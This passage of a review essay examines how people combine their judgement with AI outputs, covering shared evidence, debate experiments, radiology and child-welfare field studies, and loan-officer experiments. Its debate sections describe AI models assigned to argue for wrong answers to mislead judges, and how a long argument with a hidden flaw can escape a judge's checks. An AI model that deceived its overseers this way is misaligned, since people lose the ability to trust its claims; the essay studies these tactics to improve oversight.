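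A more capable model does not necessarily solve the problem. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, an earlier paper by the same group (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), overlap stays about the same as a model learns more from a fixed pool of information. If the officer knows 30 of 100 relevant facts and a model picks up facts at random, she will on average know 30% of the model's facts, whether it has 20 or 80. Kong and colleagues note that real models differ more than this because developers train them on different data.

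The predicted loss of accuracy from double-counting shared evidence is small. By the formula, someone who is right 76% of the time alone, gives the model full weight and shares 90% of its evidence would fall to about 75% at worst. Double-counting usually pushes her further towards the decision she was going to make anyway, so it affects her confidence more than her accuracy. That may be the greater danger if it stops her from checking. Under the formula for someone who ignores the overlap entirely, the person and model together can do worse than the better of the two but not worse than both, contrary to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), which reports that they can do worse than either alone.

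### Do people really count the evidence twice?

Kong and colleagues tested the framework on data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer, saw one from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B (both released in 2024), and then answered again. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

The workers' main mistake was giving the models too little weight, about a quarter of what they should have. The data show that the workers did not ignore the overlap completely, but not how well they allowed for it. Overlap was low, at about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. At the weight the workers gave the models, overlap would have to exceed 86% before assistance could make the workers less accurate. ChatBench therefore provides almost no evidence that false confirmation harms decisions.

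News reports also overstated the practical result. Infobae wrote that adjusting people's trust raised performance by 2.6 percentage points, but the researchers didn't adjust anyone's trust. They took cases where worker and model disagreed, and calculated what would have happened if a statistical rule had chosen between them. In this calculation, accuracy with GPT-4o rose from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone at 88.4%. With Llama, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because it couldn't judge the model's reasoning as the workers could.

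Overlap may matter more in professional work, where the person and the model often read the same file. A researcher told MIT IDE that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the model's. Amin and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which a model's predictions made diagnoses worse in some circumstances. Even in ChatBench, overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning, so a bank can't assume that its own overlap is low.

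A chatbot can also create overlap during the conversation. The framework treats the model's evidence as fixed before the two exchange views, but if an officer explains why she distrusts the decorator, the model may repeat her reasons in better prose, much as the physicians who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues often got their own diagnoses back. The officer can avoid some of this by getting the model's assessment before giving her own, then checking it for facts she didn't have. A second model's argument for lending might include something that she and the first model both missed, but if she and the models have only the accounts, she still has to ring the client to find out whether the contract is real.

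## Does it help when a second model argues against the first?

People usually judge more accurately after two models have argued for opposite answers than after questioning a single model that argues for an assigned answer. The advantage is clearest when the models can quote from a text that the judge can't see. The evidence for an advantage is weaker when there is no text to quote. Letting the judge ask questions during the debate had no measurable benefit in the experiment that tested it.

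A second model might help because a person who knows less than the first model may not know what to ask it. The loan officer may never think to ask whether the decorator has a second account, but a second model assigned to argue for the loan might look for one.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for their human supervisors. Two models each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person judges which model gave the most true, useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

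"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on vacation. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the person prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first model then points out that her passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. She didn't have to think of the passport herself. The debate also stays short because it follows one line of argument instead of listing every advantage of both places.

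The idea has a mathematical version. Let *H* be a judge who can make only quick checks, *q* the question, *x* a model's answer and *y* the opponent's reply. With one model, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* that *H* accepts?" With an opponent, the form becomes

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts

When a second model argues against the first, the first model's answer has to survive the best possible objection, and each further round adds another reply or objection. Irving and colleagues prove that if both models argue perfectly and have enough rounds, the judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes very hard problems.

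For instance, one model gives a count of the primes below a million and of those below half a million. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opposing model picks which one. They split that half again, and after about 20 rounds the dispute is about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because people are not algorithms and real models do not play perfectly. In practice the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where this is true.

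### A story that only the debaters have read

To test debate, researchers need questions with known answers that the judge can't answer alone. Many have used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In the usual version, the judge sees a question and two possible answers but not the story. The debaters have the story and can quote from it, and software marks the quotations that match the text. Because the stories are fiction, the judge's general knowledge is little help.

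*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an exchange about an alien ship carrying human passengers. The question is what the ship is mainly concerned about. The correct answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one has bounty hunters in place of the masters. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The opponent replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship again: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." A judge who had seen only the first argument might not have thought to ask why the masters wanted the passengers.

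### From no benefit to 88%

The first experiments with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. Some also saw short extracts that human writers had chosen to support each answer, and others saw the extracts with a written argument for each answer. The extracts made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

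The writers in the earlier study had not replied to each other, so the two-turn study added counter-arguments. Its 16 judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72% of the time and wrong 21%. With extracts only, they were right 75% of the time and wrong 17.5%. They declined to answer the rest. The difference between the two conditions was not significant. In both studies the judges could search the story themselves, which may have left little for the arguments to add.

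In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges could not read the story. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions in every round and chose when to stop, but they lost a few points for each extra round. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

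Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The researchers introduced consultancy several months into the project, so the two sets of sessions may differ in other ways, including who took part.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and rarely responded to its opponent's points. It was also less effective than human consultants at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

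Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better debates from GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model. For each turn it wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges, who had passed a training phase, were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. People who have read the whole story answer about 89% correctly on a slightly harder set of these questions, so debate closed most of the gap between them and the judges.

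In further tests with models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the truth is in a text that both sides can quote.

### What did the judge's own questions add?

Khan and colleagues compared judges who read a finished debate transcript with judges who could comment after each round, ask for clarification or question either debater. Accuracy was identical in both versions, which surprised the researchers because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about.

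One explanation is that the opponent already asks the important questions. A judge who hasn't read the story can ask only about what the debaters have mentioned, while the opponent knows what the other debater left out. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Questions might matter more to a judge who has her own knowledge, such as an officer who has met the decorator.

In consultancy there is no opponent, so the judge has to find the weak points alone. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes worked, but not reliably. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), but a single advocate chose all of that text, and judges did worse than they did in debate.

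This matters outside the laboratory because a person who questions one model before deciding whether to accept its answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

The quotations may account for more of debate's benefit than the arguments do. When Khan and colleagues used a model as the judge, it was less accurate without quotations, because debaters could lie more easily. It did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. The extracts in the first study by Parrish and colleagues had a similar effect on people. These results fit the idea that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the reader check the answer. A bank could try something simpler than a debate and show the officer the lines in the decorator's file that best support lending next to those that best support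 refusal.

### Claims about COVID-19

People often already have opinions about real questions, unlike questions about the plot of a story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cited sources in its arguments. The judges could ask questions in both the 448 debate sessions and the 448 consultancy sessions.

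| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges but not statistically significant for sceptical ones (*p* = 0.2). Much of the difference came from judges who started with the right answer. Mainstream judges changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates.

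### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat. Researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time so that the judge can't infer the right answer from its assignment, but people mostly consult models that are right more often than that. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

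The counts published by Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Judges ended up with the consultant's answer in 84% of sessions when it was right (*r*) and in 63% when it was wrong (*w*). If the consultant were right 80% of the time and people responded in the same way, the formula for team accuracy would give

0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.75

That is better than the 70% they reached with debate. Judges would do equally well with the two methods if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because people might respond differently to a consultant they knew to be usually right. But a formal debate gives both answers an advocate without telling the judge which one the model would have recommended, which is valuable information if the model is accurate.

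Kenton and colleagues tested a version that keeps this information. One model chooses an answer and defends it, and a second model argues against it. The judges were weaker language models, not people. When the first model argued alone, the judges accepted its answer equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, they accepted its right answers slightly less often and its wrong answers much less often. People may not respond as well, since the devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender* also made them reject more right advice.

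### When there is no hidden text

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate helps when the judge and the debaters have the same information. They used nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, logic and science, with Gemini 1.5 Pro (a 2024 model) as the debater. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other sets it helped little or not at all, and a judge who could read the article did at least as well without a debate.

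So debate seems to be a good way to give a judge facts she lacks, but there is less evidence that it helps her reason about facts she already has. The officer has the decorator's whole file. A debate might save her time by finding the important page, but these results give little reason to expect it to help her weigh what is on it. However, the judges were models, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates.

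Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, debated little-known facts about ten scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The setup used no hidden text or verified quotations. Each participant judged one session, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (*p* = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

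This is encouraging, because Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story. But the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more mistakes to correct. The published percentages imply groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, so chance could easily produce the nine-point difference in final accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss the question in small groups after reading the debate. This did not help either, as accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining the judges' separate answers by vote worked better. Group accuracy was 43.1% using their answers from before the debate and 62.5% using those from after it. A bank could have three officers read the same arguments and vote without conferring.

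### Arguments too long to check

In the example with the primes, the opponent can always tell which half contains the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a case where it can't. A dishonest debater makes a long argument with a flaw somewhere in it, and the opponent knows the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that the opponent can then do no better than guess at random.

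Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check ten. If the opponent picks the ten at random, the chance of exposing the flaw is 1%, so the lie is easier to tell than to refute. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody has found a mistake will accept this one 99% of the time. If she instead rejects all arguments that are too long to check, she will also reject the honest ones, and some true conclusions may have no short proof.

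The main theoretical reply of 2025, which Carro and colleagues cite, is the prover–estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true, so it can give a claim a low probability without identifying the exact flaw. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one. One assumption is, roughly, that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimates. This is a mathematical result, and it doesn't establish whether real arguments meet the assumptions.

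The reading experiments provide little evidence about this problem, because a few lines from a short story can often settle a question. A related worry is that the debaters may become much more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method's success rate fell as the stronger system improved.

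### Dissenting explanations

*Dissenting Explanations* (2023), by Reingold and colleagues, applies the idea of a second opinion to predictive models rather than language models. When one model makes a prediction and explains it, the person also sees an explanation from another model that disagrees. The bank could look for that second model among its near-best models, which may disagree about the decorator. If the first model's explanation is "irregular income", the other's might be "no missed payments in six years".

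The researchers tested this by asking people to judge whether reviews were deceptive. The reviews have known labels, but a reader cannot verify them directly. A single explanation did not significantly help people decide, but a dissenting explanation made them less likely to over-rely on the model.

The result comes from one task, and the researchers picked reviews that were difficult for the model, so doubting it was more likely to help. The bank's model is right 80% of the time, so showing a dissenting explanation on every file would help only if it lowered *w* more than four times as much as *r*. The bank could instead show it only when good models disagree, since its own model is most likely to be wrong on those files.

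## What do professionals do with a model that gives no reasons?

Many professionals use a model that comes with no explanation, no chat and no opposing model. They can still question its output by checking it against other evidence, such as an older scan or a family's records. Field studies suggest that they do this when they have such evidence and time to look at it, and otherwise mostly ignore the model. It is less clear whether the checks improve their decisions. The best-known study, in a hospital, observed only behaviour. A study of a child-welfare hotline measured decision quality indirectly, and an experiment with loan evaluators measured it directly.

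### Three departments in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, they watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours over ten months. They took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

Each of the three departments used a neural network with good published results. The radiologist formed her own opinion before looking at the tool's result. In all three departments, the two differed in most of the cases the researchers saw, and the tool never gave a reason.

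| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool showed | A circle around a spot on the scan | A symbol on the mammogram for a lump, calcium deposits or both | An age in years and months, marked normal or abnormal |
| What radiologists could check | A scan in thin slices, with adjustable contrast, and older scans | Mammograms, older images, medical records and sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook |
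| Did they regularly use the result? | Yes | No | No |

The lung radiologists were looking for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. On a scan, a nodule looks like a white circle, but so do hundreds of normal blood vessels and bits of bone. When the tool circled a spot that a radiologist had not marked, she zoomed in on it and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A circle that continues from slice to slice is probably a vessel, while one that suddenly disappears may be a nodule. She also changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and opened older scans to see whether it had grown.

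Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices", but the radiologists were re-examining the patient's lung at a place the tool had picked, not questioning the tool.

In one case the tool marked three spots that a radiologist had not. He checked each one, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist looked at two marked spots, recognised them as parts of bones and dismissed them. When the tool failed to load, a third radiologist messaged and then phoned a technician to get the result. After learning that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool's result.

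### Why the other two departments ignored their tools

The breast radiologists each evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day, in less than three minutes each. Their tool often marked spots that they had already seen and judged harmless, such as calcium deposits that had not changed for years. After years of this, they glanced at the marks and usually dismissed them.

The tool also gave them little help with the hardest part of their work, deciding whether a spot was malignant. A symbol showed that the tool had classified a spot as suspicious, but not what was suspicious about it. The absence of a symbol didn't help either, since a radiologist worried about a spot would not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had not marked it.

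In the bone-age department, radiologists compare an X-ray of a child's hand with textbook pictures, one for each year of age. They considered this a simple task and were keen to use the tool. But it gave ages like 11 years and 8 months, more precise than the textbook's, and they couldn't tell how it had arrived at them. One radiologist judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. She compared the X-ray with the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her estimate. Researchers had shown that the tool's algorithm could produce heat maps, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

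Many of these disagreements may not have mattered. In published tests, the tool agreed with radiologists in over 95% of cases on whether a bone age was normal. Two estimates can differ by a year and both fall within the normal range.

The departments also differed in how useful a check was for the time it took. For bone age, the radiologist had already examined all the evidence, so another look was unlikely to change her mind. The breast radiologists had more evidence to examine but no time to do it. The lung radiologists had rich evidence, and they knew from experience that the tool sometimes found a nodule they had missed.

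Lebovitz and colleagues suggest similar reasons, namely how far a tool reduces uncertainty, how much time pressure people face, and how rich their other technology is. The three departments differed in several of these ways at once, so the study can't show which mattered most.

### What the checks cost, and whether they helped

Lebovitz and colleagues report that radiologists in all three departments spent extra time because of the tools, even on simple cases, though the study did not time the checks. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for an opinion only when they are unusually unsure, but the tools produced a result for every patient. One more minute per patient would add an hour and 40 minutes to the day of a breast radiologist with 100 patients. Vendors tend to promise that such tools save time. A manager who believes this may allow less time for each case, which would discourage the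 checks.

The study did not measure whether the diagnoses were right. One breast patient had come back for more tests because a radiologist was worried about a spot the tool had not marked. A second radiologist judged it benign on the new images. If the first had trusted the tool, the patient might have avoided the tests, but nobody knew whether the spot would prove harmless in the long run.

It is therefore unclear whether the lung department used its tool better or just used it more. The lung radiologists felt more confident after checking, but they may not have been more accurate. If most of the breast tool's extra marks were false alarms, ignoring them may have been sensible.

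*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that measured radiologists' performance. On average, radiologists did not perform better when they saw a model's predictions, but they did when they saw contextual information that the model lacked. This suggests that a hospital might gain more by making patients' records easier to consult than by adding another prediction.

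### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. For each child, one model estimates how likely the county is to later place the child outside the home, and another estimates how likely someone is to call about the child again. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the family, but not the reasons for it or the data behind it. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the investigation is labelled mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

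The county later discovered that some of the software's database queries had wrongly returned zero. A parent's past contacts with the welfare system, for example, might count as zero even though they were in the records. Most scores were close to correct, but some were far off.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores. Wrong scores are normally very difficult to identify, because a high-risk score can be reasonable even if nothing happens to the family. Here, the study could recalculate each score from the corrected data. It then compared families whose displayed scores were similar but whose corrected scores differed. If workers had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated families with higher and lower corrected scores equally often.

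Workers did not rely on the displayed score alone. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. When the corrected score would have made an investigation mandatory, workers were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

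Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families labelled mandatory, and 57% of those given the label in error. Outside the highest scores, there was no clear evidence that they investigated families with inflated scores less often than families with correct ones. They investigated about 45% of referrals overall and may have had other grounds for investigating the mislabelled families, so the 57% doesn't show that they blindly followed the label.

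The workers did take some account of the software. Among families whose corrected score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the software to 71% after it.

### What the hotline workers could see

The workers heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which contained hundreds of items on each family, including earlier welfare cases and criminal history. These records were correct even where the software had used a zero. The workers also had experience reading them, having done the job before there was a score.

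The workers may not have noticed that a score was wrong. Replacing a number with zero changes nothing if the number was already zero, so the fault presumably affected families with longer records the most. A worker who had read such a record and heard an alarming report would probably have investigated whatever the score was. The study therefore shows that the score did not stop workers from using other evidence, but not that they detected errors in it. This distinction matters if the records are wrong, because a worker who relies on them will then make the same mistake as the software.

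De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly measure the quality of decisions. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. Among the families with displayed scores of 11 to 15 whom workers chose to investigate, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Many of the investigations opened despite a low score therefore seem to have been justified. But acceptance is another official's judgement, not an outcome for the child. The study also has no equivalent measure for families the workers did not investigate, so it can't show how many children they missed.

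De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that explanations would necessarily have helped. A list of the inputs might have revealed the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the list, stopped opening the records, and missed more high-risk families.

### Loan evaluators and an algorithm that contradicted itself

In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Lu and Zhang, 2025), loan evaluators made a decision, saw an algorithm's recommendation and then decided again. Across four conditions, they had either limited or rich information about applicants and saw the recommendation either with or without the algorithm's reasons.

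The experiment did measure decision quality, by counting correct approvals and correct refusals. According to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, evaluators and algorithm together did better than either alone in all four conditions. Few of the studies covered so far found this kind of complementary performance.

Tian Lu explained the result in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, and the gains came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. Their overrides were much more likely to help when the algorithm's output seemed contradictory. An example would be the bank's software recommending that the decorator be refused but listing a long record of on-time payments among its main reasons.

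Overrides that came from a difference of opinion were less useful. Wang and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed with the recommendation more often when they and the algorithm judged cases differently, but this did not improve the final decisions. The employment counsellors who overrode the ratings of college graduates had a similar problem. A model is more likely to be at fault when its reasons conflict with each other than when they conflict with an officer's beliefs, because in the second case the officer may be wrong.

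Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse, as expected given its high accuracy. If it is right on 95 of 100 applications, overriding it can improve only five decisions.

ASU News reports that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of loan defaults.

### Did the reasons matter?

Lu told ASU News that seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators' overrides more selective. But his research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that showing the reasons increased the benefit of collaboration when evaluators had rich information about applicants and decreased it when they had limited information. Perhaps the latter had little to check the reasons against.

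This makes the experiment less informative about models that give no reasons. An officer who sees only a score can't notice conflicting reasons. She might still notice that two nearly identical applicants received opposite recommendations, but only if she remembers the first when she sees the second.

ASU News doesn't give the size of the effects, but a related study suggests how large they could be. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports field experiments with a microlending platform in China. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), evaluators saw either 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history, or those 12 and about 60 more, including online shopping and phone use. With the larger set, 10.6% of loans defaulted when people decided alone, 5.2% when the machine decided alone, and 3.1% when people saw the machine's recommendation with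 an explanation. People improved on the machine only when they had both the larger set of facts and the explanations, according to Lu's research page.

The default rate fell substantially, from 5.2% to 3.1%, but it covers only approved loans. A lender can lower it by refusing more people, including some who would have repaid. Wang and colleagues' measure is better because it also counts mistaken refusals.

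### Checking against something other than the model

In all three studies, the professionals who made good use of a model had other information to check besides its output. The lung radiologists had neighbouring slices and older scans. The hotline workers had the caller's account and the family's records. The loan evaluators had the application and their own first decision, and half of them also had the algorithm's reasons. The bone-age radiologists had only an X-ray and a textbook they had just consulted, and they rarely changed their minds.

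Checking a model against other evidence works best if that evidence doesn't share the model's mistake. The county's records were correct where the software's inputs were wrong, but if the records had omitted an earlier case, only the caller could have revealed it. Similarly, a nodule hidden behind a rib may be invisible to both the radiologist and the tool, however long she studies the scan, but may show up on an image taken from another angle.

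*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers can override a model's recommendations. The officers added more to profits when they gathered and used soft information, meaning facts that are hard to put into a table, and less when they were averse to algorithms or mentally tired. The model uses 20,000 variables, according to the researchers' slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), so people seem able to find useful information that even a very large dataset lacks.

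This study measured decision quality in money, but the amounts are estimates. A discussant's slides, also titled *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), point out that nobody observed what would have happened if the company had followed the model. The researchers had to assume, among other things, that default risk would have been the same under the model's decisions as under the officers', even though the loans could have differed in size and terms.

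In a field experiment at an American car-parts chain, which the editors' introduction attributes to Kesavan and colleagues, letting staff adjust the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The benefit was greater for products with less sales history for the algorithm to use. The fashion company's employees, by contrast, did worse when they overruled a formula they could read.

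Knowing what information the model lacks is therefore useful. The editors also describe three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own estimate and the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had important information that the algorithm lacked. As a result, they followed it too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced this mistake.

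A bank could give its officers such a list even with an opaque model. The loan officer still wouldn't know why the decorator scored 71, but she would know that the score can't reflect his two-year contract.

She would also need to be able to judge an application without the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers hired after the software arrived would be as good at resisting wrong scores as colleagues who had learned to read the records without it. They couldn't test this, because all the workers they studied had trained before the score existed.

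## Do people use the chance to question a model?

People often don't use the chance to question a model. In an experiment with real loans, about 80% of people chose to see a model's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it. People examine a model's output more when checking is quick or a mistake would cost them money. But when an explanation might reveal something awkward about a profitable decision, paying people for results makes them less willing to look at it. Designs that push people to think can reduce over-reliance, but they usually take more time, and users often like them less.

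People's own accounts of how carefully they check AI answers are a poor guide to what they do. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions, 143 of the 180 participants said that they always or often compared options and checked details when they worked with AI. Two-thirds of the answers they then saw broke a stated requirement, but they opened a source for fewer than half of the answers. When they could write a request to the assistant, they named the planted error for about 23% of all answers and asked the assistant to check a requirement for only 3%.

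### Real loans and unwanted explanations

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had online participants act as loan officers for a private American lender. Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one whom a model had rated low risk and one it had rated high risk (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Explanations on Mute*). Chan's (2025) preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, planned for 2,500 participants. They could follow the model and approve a $10,000 loan for the low-risk borrower only, or override it and approve both. The lender would act on the answers of randomly selected participants.

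Half of the participants were meant to have no stake in repayment. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that they received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while the others' $1.00 bonus depended on repayment. Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation. The fullest explanation was a SHAP list that included the borrower's race and gender among the reasons for the high-risk rating.

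Participants whose pay depended on repayment asked for the prediction more often than the others, but they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The gap was about ten points when the experiment drew attention to a possible check for unfairness. It almost disappeared when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, such as whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even, so these participants were not avoiding extra reading in general.

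Chan interprets this as willful ignorance. Someone who lends only to the low-risk borrower has the best chance of a bonus. If she learns that the model penalised the other borrower for being a Black woman, she has to either give up part of that chance or knowingly profit from the bias, and she can avoid that choice by not asking.

The explanations changed some decisions. When they showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Most people therefore still followed the model's recommendation after learning of the bias. Other participants could pay a little to cut someone's bonus. They punished people who had accepted biased advice for their own gain, and imposed larger penalties on those who had chosen not to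 find out about the bias.

The two bonuses differed in size as well as in what they rewarded. But the gap shrank when the demographic details were left out, so the difference in bonus size alone can't explain it.

This experiment provides little evidence about whether explanations help people catch a model's wrong predictions. Following the model was the profitable choice, and skipping the explanation made an officer's decisions worse only if they were judged on fairness as well as repayment. Professional loan officers have legal duties and colleagues who may review their files, so they might look at explanations more often than the online participants did, or have more reason to avoid knowing what the explanations show.

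### Undervaluing a useful explanation

The second experiment in *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) removed the question of fairness. Chan planned it for 1,000 people, who had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The model had labelled the borrower high risk, and the borrower's record showed a two-year gap in employment. Participants could bid for a one-line explanation of the main reason for the label.

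After a first round of bidding, they learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years on an accredited training course and had not been dismissed, and then they bid again. The model was trained on records in which a gap usually meant a dismissal, so it may have wrongly treated this one as a sign of dismissal.

This news makes the explanation more useful. If the gap was the main reason for the label, the participant should give the label much less weight. If the main reason was something else, such as a large debt, the news gives her little reason to discount the label. Suppose, for illustration, that the two cases are equally likely. Knowing about the course, she puts the chance of repayment at 80% if the gap was the main reason and at 30% if it was not. Without the explanation, the overall chance is 55%, so she predicts repayment and is right 55% of the time. With the explanation,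 she can predict repayment in the first case and default in the second, and is right 75% of the time.

People's bids nevertheless fell by 25.6% after they learned about the course. Bids rose, by 23.7%, only when participants had a short guide that worked through the two cases. Chan concludes that people fail to reason contingently, that is, to think through what they would do for each possible explanation. Participants may also have felt that knowing about the course was enough to decide.

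Everyone bid in the same order, so some of the fall could reflect fading curiosity. Fading curiosity can't account for all of it, since bids rose among people who had the guide, although the guide may also have led people to think the explanation was worth buying.

The loan officer could easily make the same mistake with the decorator. She knows about his two-year contract, so she has more reason than anyone to ask whether irregular income produced his score of 71. But she may feel less need to ask, because she already has information the model lacks.

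People who ask a model for an explanation may not act on what they learn. *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, by Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues, found that seeking an explanation had a limited effect on whether people followed a recommendation in a task about online rentals.

### Saying "I don't know"

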